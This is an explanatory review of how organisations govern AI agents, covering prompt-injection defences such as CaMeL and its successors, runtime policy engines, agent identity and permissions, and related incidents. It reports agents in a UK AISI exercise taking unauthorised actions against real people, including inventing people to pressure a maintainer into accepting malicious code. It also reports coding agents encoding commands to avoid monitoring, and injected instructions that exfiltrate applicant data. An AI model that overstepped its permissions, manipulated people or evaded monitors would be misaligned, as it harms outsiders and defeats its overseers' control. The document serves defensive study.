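Hugging Face found the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through security data. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters enforced the providers' policies even though Hugging Face was defending itself. The company then switched to an open model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days.

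### What happened at the UK AI Security Institute

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

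AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, and helped it notify the users involved. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it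 depended on people being careful.

Both organisations had switched off safeguards that ordinary users' agents would have, so the incidents don't show how often agents in normal use harm outsiders. They also don't test the argument about conflicting interests, since neither operator stood to gain from an attack. They do bear on the reply about reputation. OpenAI and AISI had strong reasons to avoid harming anyone and far more expertise than most companies, yet neither had a monitor that stopped its agents in time, so the outsiders had to rely on their own defences.

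### Finding out whose agent it was

Chocron and colleagues use the Hugging Face case to explain why it is hard to trace an agent to its owner. The victim has a record of what the agent did, but usually nothing that identifies the account behind it. The company that supplies the model can link each request to an account but can't observe what the agent does with the answers, so neither can trace the agent alone. At Hugging Face, the model's supplier was also running the agents, which should have made tracing easier than when a customer rents a model from a vendor.

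Human attackers are hard to trace too, and Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases. Investigators can combine records from several companies and use legal powers to obtain more. But each case needs its own investigation, and agents can cause incidents faster than people can investigate them. These methods also work only if someone has the missing records. If a company runs its agent's model on its own machines, no outside vendor has a log of what the model received or produced.

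## How can an organisation enforce rules without relying on a monitor's judgement?

An organisation can build some of its rules into the systems that its agents have to use. Suppose a company has an agent that pays invoices. A monitor agent could judge whether a payment is suspicious from the supplier, the amount and the paying agent's recent behaviour, but a persuasive invoice may mislead it. The payment system can instead look up the paying agent's limit and refuse any larger sum, however the invoice is worded. A manager digitally signs the limit so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

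A rule like this would have prevented the mistaken server purchase, because the buyer's ordering system would have looked up the current limit before sending the acceptance.

However, the payment system checks much less than the monitor does. It would let through a fraudulent invoice for $900. An agent with a limit of $10,000 per payment could also spend $18,000 by making two payments of $9,000. The company can prevent this by limiting the total, but then the software has to keep track of what the agent has already spent.

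### Rules about a sequence of actions

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a formal account of rules that depend on earlier actions. They define a policy as a function:

π(agent, path so far, proposed action, shared state) → a number from 0 to 1

The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. The function has four inputs:

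- **Agent:** its registered identity, including its purpose, owner and tools.
- **Path so far:** the steps the agent has completed, with their inputs and results. This is the agent's trajectory.
- **Proposed action:** the type of action and its details, such as an email and its recipient.
- **Shared state:** facts about the company's other agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.

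The sequence of an agent's actions matters because two actions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Suppose a company lets its support agent read customer records and email outsiders, but doesn't want it to email outsiders after reading a record. An ordinary permission list can't express this rule, because it specifies only which agents may take which types of action.

| Steps completed | Proposed action | Permission list | Rule on the path |
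|---|---|---|---|
| None | Email a supplier | Allows | Allows (0) |
| Emailed a supplier | Read a customer record | Allows | Allows (0) |
| None | Read a customer record | Allows | Allows (0) |
| Read a customer record | Email a supplier | Allows | Blocks (1) |

Software can enforce this rule without rereading the trajectory. It sets a flag when the agent reads a customer record and checks the flag before each outgoing email.

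Some violations involve more than one agent. A bank might separate its advisory work from its trading so that traders can't profit from knowing about confidential deals. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent, each may have acted within its own permissions, so the bank needs the shared state to catch the violation.

Kaptein and colleagues argue that written instructions to an agent don't count as enforcement. Telling an agent never to email customer data makes it less likely to try, but doesn't stop the email if it does try. They argue the same about policy-checking software that the agent can choose whether to call, because compliance is then voluntary.

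They also require a policy to give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. An AI monitor may not meet this requirement, but its verdict can be a step in the path. For example, a rule could refuse any payment that a monitor hasn't approved. The software would reliably check that the approval exists, but the approval could still be a mistake.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores:

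v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The company then sets thresholds for v that determine whether the action goes ahead, waits for a person or fails. The formula treats the policies as independent, and low scores add up quickly. Ten policies that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.40, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

The scores aren't yet reliable probabilities either. Nobody has enough data to calibrate them, so Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of software, treats them as measures of severity in its product. Yes-or-no rules such as the one in the table avoid this problem, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to take that form. Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, and the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

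### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

The rule against sending email after reading a customer record would block a message about a late delivery even if the message contained no customer data, because the software tracks only what the agent has read. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and where it goes.

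*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a plan that CaMeL might run. The agent reads the messages in a team channel, finds Bob's email address there and sends him "Meeting at 3pm".

CaMeL divides this work between two models. The planning model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, without seeing the channel. The other model reads the channel and extracts the address, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

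The trusted request therefore determines which actions can happen and in what order (the control flow) before any outside text arrives. If an attacker posts a message in the channel asking for the company's passwords, it may fool the model that reads it, but the program has no step that sends passwords.

The attacker could still trick that model into returning a false address for Bob. To limit this, CaMeL labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels before each tool call. A company could allow messages only to addresses from a trusted source. That would stop the attack, but it would also block messages to Bob's real address, which comes from the same untrusted source.

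Reports vary widely on how much this protection reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) cites CaMeL's result on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With its data rules off, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs using GPT-5.2 and 71% using another model. With the rules on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate, and Garby and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system. But banking tasks often require an agent to act on what it reads in a file, which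 the rules restrict. A company should therefore measure the drop on its own tasks before relying on the seven-point gap.

### What CaMeL's successors add

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL can leak secrets when a program leaves a variable unchanged. For example, a program might change a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret if the program changes it, but not if the program skips the change. A later step can then send an email that depends on the unlabelled variable and reveals that the balance is high. The researchers' own system tracks such cases, and they proved its guarantees with a computer proof checker. Enforcement systems need this kind of scrutiny because a fault in the software can undermine a good rule.

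CaMeL checks its rules one tool call at a time, so a long job can fail at the last step. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. One of their examples is a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network:

Always(disconnected → approved)

CaMeLoT translates the plan into a model of every order in which its steps could run. If one of them breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which can then revise the plan. CaMeLoT can also check that something will eventually happen, such as the closing of every open incident ticket:

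Always(open → Eventually closed)

This can catch some of the unfulfilled obligations that monitors often miss, if someone has written the obligation down. CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans, because it assumes that a loop in a plan could repeat any number of times. It can also use a language model to translate written requirements into formulas, and a mistranslation would make it enforce the wrong rule.

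Another gap appears when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

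The first two agents treated the planted text as data, as CaMeL is designed to ensure. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. The messaging agent then added a step that emailed the applicants' information to the attacker.

Multi-CaMeL, developed by Peters-Gill and colleagues, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. In tests across five models, planted attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work.

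Fixing the plan in advance lowered the success rate even with CaMeL's data rules switched off. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the agent needed an extra step that became clear only after it saw a result, and its fixed program didn't include one.

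### Where to put the checkpoints

CaMeL requires an agent that writes its whole plan as a program. Tallam's five-plane architecture, published in June 2026, is designed to add checks to many kinds of agent. A central rule engine, which Tallam calls the reasoning plane, makes each decision. The other four planes are the company's existing network, identity, device and data systems, which carry out the decision. If any system that must act first can't do its part, the action doesn't go ahead.

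The rule engine can intervene at seven points:

| Checkpoint | What the software can check |
|---|---|
| The agent forms a plan | Whether the steps together break a rule |
| It looks for information | Which documents it may search |
| It chooses a tool | Whether it may use that tool for this task |
| It fills in the details | The recipient, the amount and other values |
| The action is about to take effect | Everything known so far, with a last chance to prevent it |
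| The result comes back | Whether the agent should receive it |
| The system records the action | Whether the record is complete |

The engine can do more than allow or refuse an action. It can pause the agent, ask a person, reduce the agent's permissions, rewrite the action, wait for a condition to hold, or undo earlier steps. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

The engine also limits what agents can delegate. Each time one agent passes work to another, it signs a list of permissions that can only be the same as its own or shorter. If a manager gives an agent permission to read accounts but not to issue refunds, no agent further down the chain can issue refunds for that task, even if it is allowed to in other work. Permissions expire, and a delegated permission can't outlast the original.

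Tallam tested a small version of the rule engine on 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation. The engine calculated the permissions correctly every time, and a decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The test involved no live agent and only simulated the four company systems, so it provides little evidence of how well the architecture would work in practice. Tallam notes that agent software almost always allows a check just before an action takes effect, but few products allow one when the agent forms its plan.

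*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the model can't operate the company's systems directly. It submits a structured request, such as "shut down server A7x", with a reason. A control layer checks the request against written rules and the actual state of the systems. If the request passes, the control layer carries it out with a credential that expires when the action is complete. The model receives invented names for the servers, not their real addresses.

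The control layer also checks the model's stated reason. If the model asks to shut down a server because its processor is overloaded, but the measured load is only 15%, the request fails. Anthropic's auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't mislead it, whereas He and Yu's system tests them. He and Yu describe the test as deterministic, but don't explain how software turns a reason written in ordinary language into something it can compare with a measurement.

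In He and Yu's simulation of cloud operations, the rules blocked 2,325 of 2,500 unsafe requests and the check on reasons blocked the other 175. The control layer added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The researchers assembled the requests themselves and included the kinds of contradiction that the check on reasons looks for. The result therefore shows that the checks work on expected cases, but it does not measure how many unexpected requests would get through.

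Their formal guarantee also assumes that every change to the company's systems goes through the control layer. They try to ensure this by giving only the control layer the credentials to make changes. If an agent finds another credential or runs its own code, it may bypass the rules entirely, just as it can bypass a monitor.

### Questions that software can't settle

Software can use fixed rules to check whether a sum exceeds a limit, an approval is on record, or an address came from a company's supplier list. Such rules can't determine whether an invoice is honest or a sales message misleads its reader, because those questions require judging meaning, and the recorded facts may be consistent with either answer.

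In one AgentDojo task, the user asks an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's instructions, the file's location and the type of action are the same as in the honest case, so a rule that checks only these would treat both payments the same way.

This task produced the only two successful attacks in 1,296 runs of Garby and colleagues' own system. The researchers had allowed the planning model to approve certain uses of untrusted data before seeing that data, so that the agent could do useful work. Removing this option blocked the attack but also prevented the agent from paying a genuine bill from a file. With one model, the agent completed 62.5% of banking runs, down from 75%.

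A company can sometimes write a rule that depends on a fact rather than on a judgement of meaning. It might pay only accounts on an approved list. The payment system can enforce this rule perfectly, but someone still has to decide which suppliers belong on the list, and an approved supplier can still send a false invoice.

Someone also has to think of the rule before it is needed. Tallam warns that companies underestimate this work because many of their protections exist only as unwritten habits. A rule can also be too specific. If a company requires approval for "sending an external email", an agent might share a file through a public link without approval. Tallam recommends attaching the requirement to the underlying power, here sending data outside the company, so that it covers every route the system can recognise.

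An agent might search for such gaps. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan around the rules, but they call this assumption fragile. OpenAI found that some of its coding agents had encoded commands to avoid monitoring, which suggests that companies shouldn't depend on this assumption.

### Whose agents the rules bind

All these designs work only if the organisation can put its own software between an agent and the systems it uses. Kaptein and colleagues say their framework covers agents within a single organisation, and leave trust, liability and information sharing between organisations to later work. If a company uses another firm's agent service and receives only its logs, it can check afterwards whether an action broke the rules, but can't prevent the action.

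The other designs also have gaps when agents belong to different organisations. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter must run the agents on both sides of a request, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that deal with each other as equals. Tallam's audit records include identifiers that could link one company's entries to another's, but the architecture doesn't specify how companies would join the records and verify the result.

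The controls an organisation builds into its own systems, like a monitor it runs itself, restrict only its own agents. A supplier could therefore install all these controls and still accept the mistaken server order, unless the buyer supplied a signed record of its current spending limit.

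## What shared systems let organisations check each other's agents?

A supplier can rely on a signed spending limit only if it can tell whose limit it is and whether it is still current, which no company can arrange alone. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use the term "agent infrastructure" for technical systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they deal with others. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, which affect everyone on the road, whereas driver training improves individual drivers.

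### Who answers for the agent

Before the supplier considers an offer, it needs to know who will answer for the agent that made it. Chan and colleagues call the solution identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. That person or company is the agent's principal, the party that the agent acts for and that answers for it.

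The link between an agent and its principal needn't be public. A number plate lets the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's details until someone needs them for a legal claim. Binding establishes which company is responsible for the agent, but that company may still be dishonest, or a thief may have stolen the agent's credentials.

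Existing logins allow some of this checking. When a company's agent signs in to a supplier's website, the site can link the agent's actions to the company's account. Many such logins use a standard called OAuth, which gives the agent a token that allows limited access without a password. But Chan and colleagues point out that each token works with only one service, and that an account may identify its holder only by a pseudonym. An agent that cheated three suppliers could look like three unrelated customers. If all three recognised the same agent ID, they could connect the cases, and the ID could also link the agent to any subagents it launched.

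A supplier might also want to know how the buyer controls its agent, for example whether a person reviews large purchases. An auditor could check this and attach a certificate to the agent's ID. But TRUSTe, an earlier certification scheme, often issued privacy certificates to websites without checking the sites, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones. It may also not yet be possible to test some of the most useful claims, such as a limit on how often an agent will break a safety rule.

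Investigators can sometimes trace an agent that never registered. Chocron and colleagues propose placing a distinctive piece of text, or canary, where the unknown agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's provider searches its records for the text to find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and canaries that relied on meaning rather than exact words survived paraphrasing. The method works only if the provider keeps records and cooperates, and it doesn't help a supplier decide whether to accept an order.

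Shared systems for checking agents seem to be furthest ahead in card payments. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, according to Reid and colleagues. Some customers of two large banks can authorise an agent to make purchases, and the shop, its bank and the customer's bank can recognise that an agent made the payment. Visa and Stripe launched similar systems around the same time. Outside payments, a common system can be missing even within one government. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the US official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

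### What the agent may agree to

The supplier may know that an agent belongs to a reputable buyer without knowing how much the agent is allowed to spend. The buyer can give the agent a signed permission that states the kind of deal, the maximum amount and an expiry time. The supplier's software checks the signature with a key the buyer has published, so it needs no access to the buyer's systems.

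A permission can become outdated if the buyer changes its mind. If the buyer cut its limit from $20,000 to $10,000, a week-long permission for the old amount would still look valid until it expired. If permissions lasted ten minutes, the agent would have to collect a new one before closing the deal, and the old limit could be used for at most ten minutes after the change. Alternatively, the supplier could ask the buyer's server just before the sale whether the permission still stands. That leaves almost no time for an outdated permission to be accepted, but it holds up the deal if the server is down.

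The buyer also has to keep its maximum secret during the negotiation. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that reveal one fact without the details, for example that a buyer has enough money but not how much. The buyer's system could likewise confirm that a price is within the limit without revealing the limit. It should do this only once, for the final price, because a supplier that could keep asking would need at most 15 yes-or-no answers to find any whole-dollar limit up to $20,000.

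Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give long-running agents permissions that expire quickly. In their design, AgentBound, the owner signs a standing delegation, which sets the outer limits of what the agent may do but can't authorise any action by itself. At the start of each work cycle, software uses the delegation to issue a short-lived permission for that cycle's task under the owner's latest rules. If the owner lowered the spending limit, the new limit would apply from the next cycle without anyone reauthorising the agent.

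A valid permission shows that the buyer allowed a deal of this kind and size, but someone may still have misled the agent into agreeing to it.

Ordinary software routinely uses tokens of this sort, and the US standards agency, NIST (2026), published final guidelines in September on protecting them from misuse. The guidelines cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, as Jadhav (2026) explains in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. Work on permissions that pass between different companies' agents is at an earlier stage. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a draft on narrow, short-lived permissions between agents, which was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that develops internet standards.

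Vendors are also building their own systems. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform combines controls on an agent's identity, authority and access with optional monitoring in hardware, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). A supplier benefits from such a product only if its software can recognise and check the permissions the product issues.

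### What the common protocols cover

Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that two open protocols for agents' messages are already in wide use. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools. A tool server lists each tool with its description and accepted inputs, and the agent's software calls the tools in a standard format.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, address and accepted login methods. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's progress and receive the result. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation, which hosts open software projects, took it over that June. Version 1.0 came out in 2026.

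Both protocols work with ordinary web logins, so a server can check which account is calling. They leave the companies to decide what an agent may agree to and what evidence each side keeps. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their tools or reasoning, which protects trade secrets but gives a supplier's monitor little to check beyond the messages.

Participants that use a common format may still mean different things by terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment", so Reid and colleagues recommend that they agree on definitions.

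The tools an agent finds through MCP may have had little human review. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute that found the share of tools on MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If a tool from a public directory secretly collects the data it receives, there may be no review board to remove it.

### Checks at the boundaries between agents

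In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested whether checks on the messages between agents could stop prompt injection. They built a team of six agents to analyse financial documents. One agent coordinated the others, which retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output.

The attacker could plant text in material an agent would read, but didn't control the agents. Paul and Nandy tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran the team on three models and reported the highest success rate for each kind of attack.

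In the first tests, the only defence was written instructions to reject unauthorised requests. Later tests added four other defences, one at a time and then all together. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, grouped by entry point or target.

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Coordination of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
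| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Content checks at each agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitor for unusual message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four defences cut the overall success rate of attacks from 31.2% to 4.2%. The last row averages about 3.2% if each kind of attack counts equally, and they don't explain the difference, but the drop is large either way.

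The results for messages between agents are harder to interpret. Content checks covered every message but didn't reduce these attacks at all, while signatures, which leave the content unchanged, almost eliminated them. Paul and Nandy explain that an attacker can't forge a signature. That would stop a fake message, but a misled agent could still sign a harmful one with its own key. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, a signature identifies the writer of a message without making its content safe. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the 2.8% figure if the other side's agent might be compromised.

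The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task with 15 messages, or about 5%. The content checker flagged harmless content 2.3% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each message, about 29% of 15-message tasks would have at least one false alarm.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All are much older than the models companies use now, and newer models often resist injection better. But the attacks didn't adapt to the new defences, and Paul and Nandy cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat advanced defences more than 85% of the time.

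All six agents belonged to one system, so the experiment didn't cross an organisational boundary. A company dealing with a stranger's agent could still check incoming content and restrict its own agents' tools, but signatures would require the other side to take part. The monitor for unusual patterns could read every message in the system. In a deal between several organisations, no company could do that unless they all shared their traffic.

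### What a signed record proves

If a deal goes wrong, the companies need to find out what happened. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions, and that a shared identity system join these records into one log. Signing adds a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. If each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, a company can't change an old entry undetected once others have seen the later ones.

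A signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. If the supplier signs an entry saying it has shipped ten servers, the buyer can later prove that the supplier made this claim, but the servers may never have left the warehouse. A company can also leave an action out of its log. The other side can expose a missing message because it has its own copy, but people outside the company may not know that a permission check was left out.

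A shared log could still help with the server purchase. When the buyer lowered its limit, it could have logged a fingerprint of the new amount combined with a random number, so that the supplier couldn't work out the limit by trying likely values. In a dispute, the buyer would reveal both numbers, and an arbitrator could confirm that the buyer hadn't invented the change afterwards. The arbitrator would still have to decide who bears the loss.

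AgentBound produces a more detailed record, called a governance receipt, which covers the reasons for a decision as well as the action. Before an agent acts, AgentBound consults three sources: the permission the agent holds, the owner's signed rules, and a description from the site where the action will take effect. The site might declare, for example, that the action is irreversible. The strictest of the three verdicts wins, and any conditions add up. Kaul and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to launch a campaign:

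| Part of the receipt | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Launch campaign |
| Permission (reference d-118) | Permit |
| Owner's rules (version 3) | Review |
| Final decision | Review |
| Condition | Human approval |

The agent signs the receipt first. The AgentBound service then signs the whole document, including the agent's signature, so any later change to the action or the decision would be detectable. The receipt identifies the versions of the permission, the rules and the site's description that were used. An auditor can retrieve them, rerun the decision and check that the result is the same.

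This replay shows that AgentBound applied the stated rules to the stated facts, but it can't show that the facts were correct, the rules were fair to anyone else, or the action took place as described. The replay also requires access to the rules, and a buyer would be unwilling to show a supplier rules that revealed how the buyer negotiates. The two companies could use an independent auditor instead.

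Everyone who relies on a receipt must also trust the service that signed it. If the buyer ran that service, the supplier would get a clearer account of the buyer's decision but no assurance that the buyer was running the service honestly. Kaul and colleagues leave rules for several parties and a common receipt format to future work, and haven't yet reported any test results. Two of the three work at eBay, which runs the kind of marketplace where such a service might be used.

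Joining logs between companies is also still largely a proposal. Reid and colleagues adapt the idea from AIUC-1, which applies it within a single organisation. The CoordX protocol, examined in the next section, gives every party its own copy of the log.

### Correcting a mistake

Mistakes are easiest to correct before a deal becomes binding. Reid and colleagues recommend that, just before that point, each agent send a structured statement of the terms so that their principals or monitors can compare the two. In the server purchase, this would reveal a disagreement about the price or delivery date but would not, by itself, reveal the outdated limit.

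A clearance period gives people more time to cancel an order. If the marketplace waited 24 hours before making an order final, the buyer could cancel it when the accounts team noticed the price. But the supplier would have to hold the servers for a day without knowing whether it had sold them. Chan and colleagues expect sellers to resist cancellation rights because frequent reversals make demand hard to predict.

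Easy cancellation also reduces a buyer's incentive to supervise its agent, because someone else pays for the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversals like insurance, by charging whoever uses them a premium or a share of the cost. Some harm can't be reversed, such as the disclosure of a customer list to a competitor.

The companies could also put the payment in escrow, where a third party holds the money until delivery. Software can release the money automatically if it can verify the delivery, but it needs a reliable source, because a false delivery notice would also release the payment.

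Once a deal is final, organisations can seek a remedy through a dispute process. Reid and colleagues advise participants to specify the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and the cancellation periods in advance. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and US law gives consumers a right to dispute credit card charges. These dispute processes would need far more capacity to handle many more claims, including some that agents file themselves.

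An incident such as a data leak may affect several companies, and Reid and colleagues recommend that they agree a joint response plan beforehand. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for instance, had to connect their separate investigations while an incident was still unfolding. Agents could also report suspicious behaviour by other agents. Chan and colleagues consider such reports especially useful when an agent runs on its owner's machines and no vendor is monitoring it. But attackers could flood a reporting system with convincing false reports, so its operator would need to know who sent each one.

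### Who can make the other side take part

A company can refuse to deal with an agent that has no verified identity or signed permission. This works for a large buyer whose suppliers need its business, but a small company that insisted on the same terms might lose customers.

Reid and colleagues describe shared frameworks in which one contract can require several companies to report incidents, test their agents together and follow standards of conduct. Shared software enforces the rules it can check, but neither the contract nor the software binds companies that haven't joined.

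Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to drive adoption, because platforms can require identity checks for entry and have their own reasons to do so, such as preventing fraud. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. Platforms that already verify their drivers and couriers could do the same for agents.

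Standards bodies can make systems compatible, but they usually can't compel anyone to use them. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes it as potentially the most consequential federal initiative yet for autonomous AI. Earlier that month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) had raised basic questions, such as which details an agent's identity must include, whether to tie it to an organisational boundary, and how to revoke an agent's keys.

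NIST (2026) proposes a demonstration that would use commercially available technology and lead to a practical guide. It invited comments until 2 April and received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the demonstration concerns agents in enterprise settings, so it may not settle how strangers' agents should identify themselves to each other.

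The work was still at the design stage in the autumn. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* for giving agents a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) continued NIST's series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. A conference session on 10 November covered the public feedback and NIST's next steps.

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies, but these mostly concern their own systems. The Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Both the developer and the company using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and the company using it must also monitor how it works. Under the original text, most of these duties apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for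 most high-risk systems. An agent that buys servers would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk category.

On either timetable, these duties don't give a company access to a counterparty's agent. The closest provision in the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to analyse, where relevant, how those systems interact with other AI systems, but it gives them no right to the other company's logs. A regulator can demand a developer's logs, so an injured company could complain to the regulator and hope that it investigates. The Act also requires developers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could help meet this duty, but the duty protects people, not other companies' agents.

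A contract is the most direct way for a company to obtain a counterparty's records or require the counterparty to monitor its own agent. In an open environment, where no contract exists, the company's only practical option may be to refuse the deal.

### What companies give up

Each of these systems gives outsiders information that a company might prefer to keep private. Logs can reveal prices, suppliers and negotiating tactics. If every participant holds a full copy, as in CoordX, any private data in an entry reaches all of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues add that encrypting the entries does not hide who is dealing with whom, or when, from a service that relays them.

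A log that nobody can alter makes it hard to delete a customer's personal details. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents work with placeholders instead of names or dates of birth. Separate software then fills in only the details that a particular recipient is allowed to have. Chan and colleagues warn that identity systems could discourage whistleblowers by reducing anonymity, and that a leaked record of an agent's activity could help attackers choose targets and plant instructions on the sites the agent visits most.

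Different vendors' systems may also fail to work together. Reid and colleagues note that participants who build agents with Microsoft, Amazon and Google tools can share infrastructure only if those tools are compatible, and that no institution clearly has the job of connecting their identity systems. A vendor may prefer incompatibility, since an agent with years of good conduct on one marketplace might have to rebuild its reputation on another, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google.

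A flawed standard can also be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share routes for internet traffic. It lets any network announce a route without proof. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, yet network operators have been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes.

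Relying on one platform creates a different risk. A marketplace that runs the identity register, the log and the dispute process can enforce its rules on every participant, but it could also favour its own agents, and other participants might have no independent record to prove it.

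## What happened when different enforcement arrangements were tested?

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who designed the CoordX system for shared records, published an experiment on what happens when the organisation that hosts a shared platform cheats. They put ten AI agents in a simulated town called CoordX World, varied how the town enforced its rules, and counted the crimes. The experiment has four studies with 79 main runs, and they registered each study's hypotheses and methods before running it. Studies 1 to 3 compare preventing crimes with punishing them. Study 4 compares a central host with a record that each organisation checks for itself.

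### The town and its crimes

CoordX World is a smaller copy of a simulation by the company Emergence AI. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave agents more than 120 tools and ran five towns for 15 days, each with a different model or mix of models. The town that ran on Grok became extremely violent and lost all ten of its agents within four days. Emergence AI hasn't released the software, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from its published prompts, character profiles and logs. Their version has 39 tools and runs for two or three simulated days. They used only Grok because they wanted the hardest case, but they had to use a newer version.

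In each simulated hour, every living agent takes a turn, in which it can move, talk, work, vote or recharge its energy. An agent that stays at zero energy for ten hours dies. An agent commits a crime when it calls one of four tools (punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to a building) and the town's software carries out the call. Most of the crimes were intimidation, the mildest of the four. Software can recognise every crime from the name of the tool, so enforcing the rules never required a judgement about meaning.

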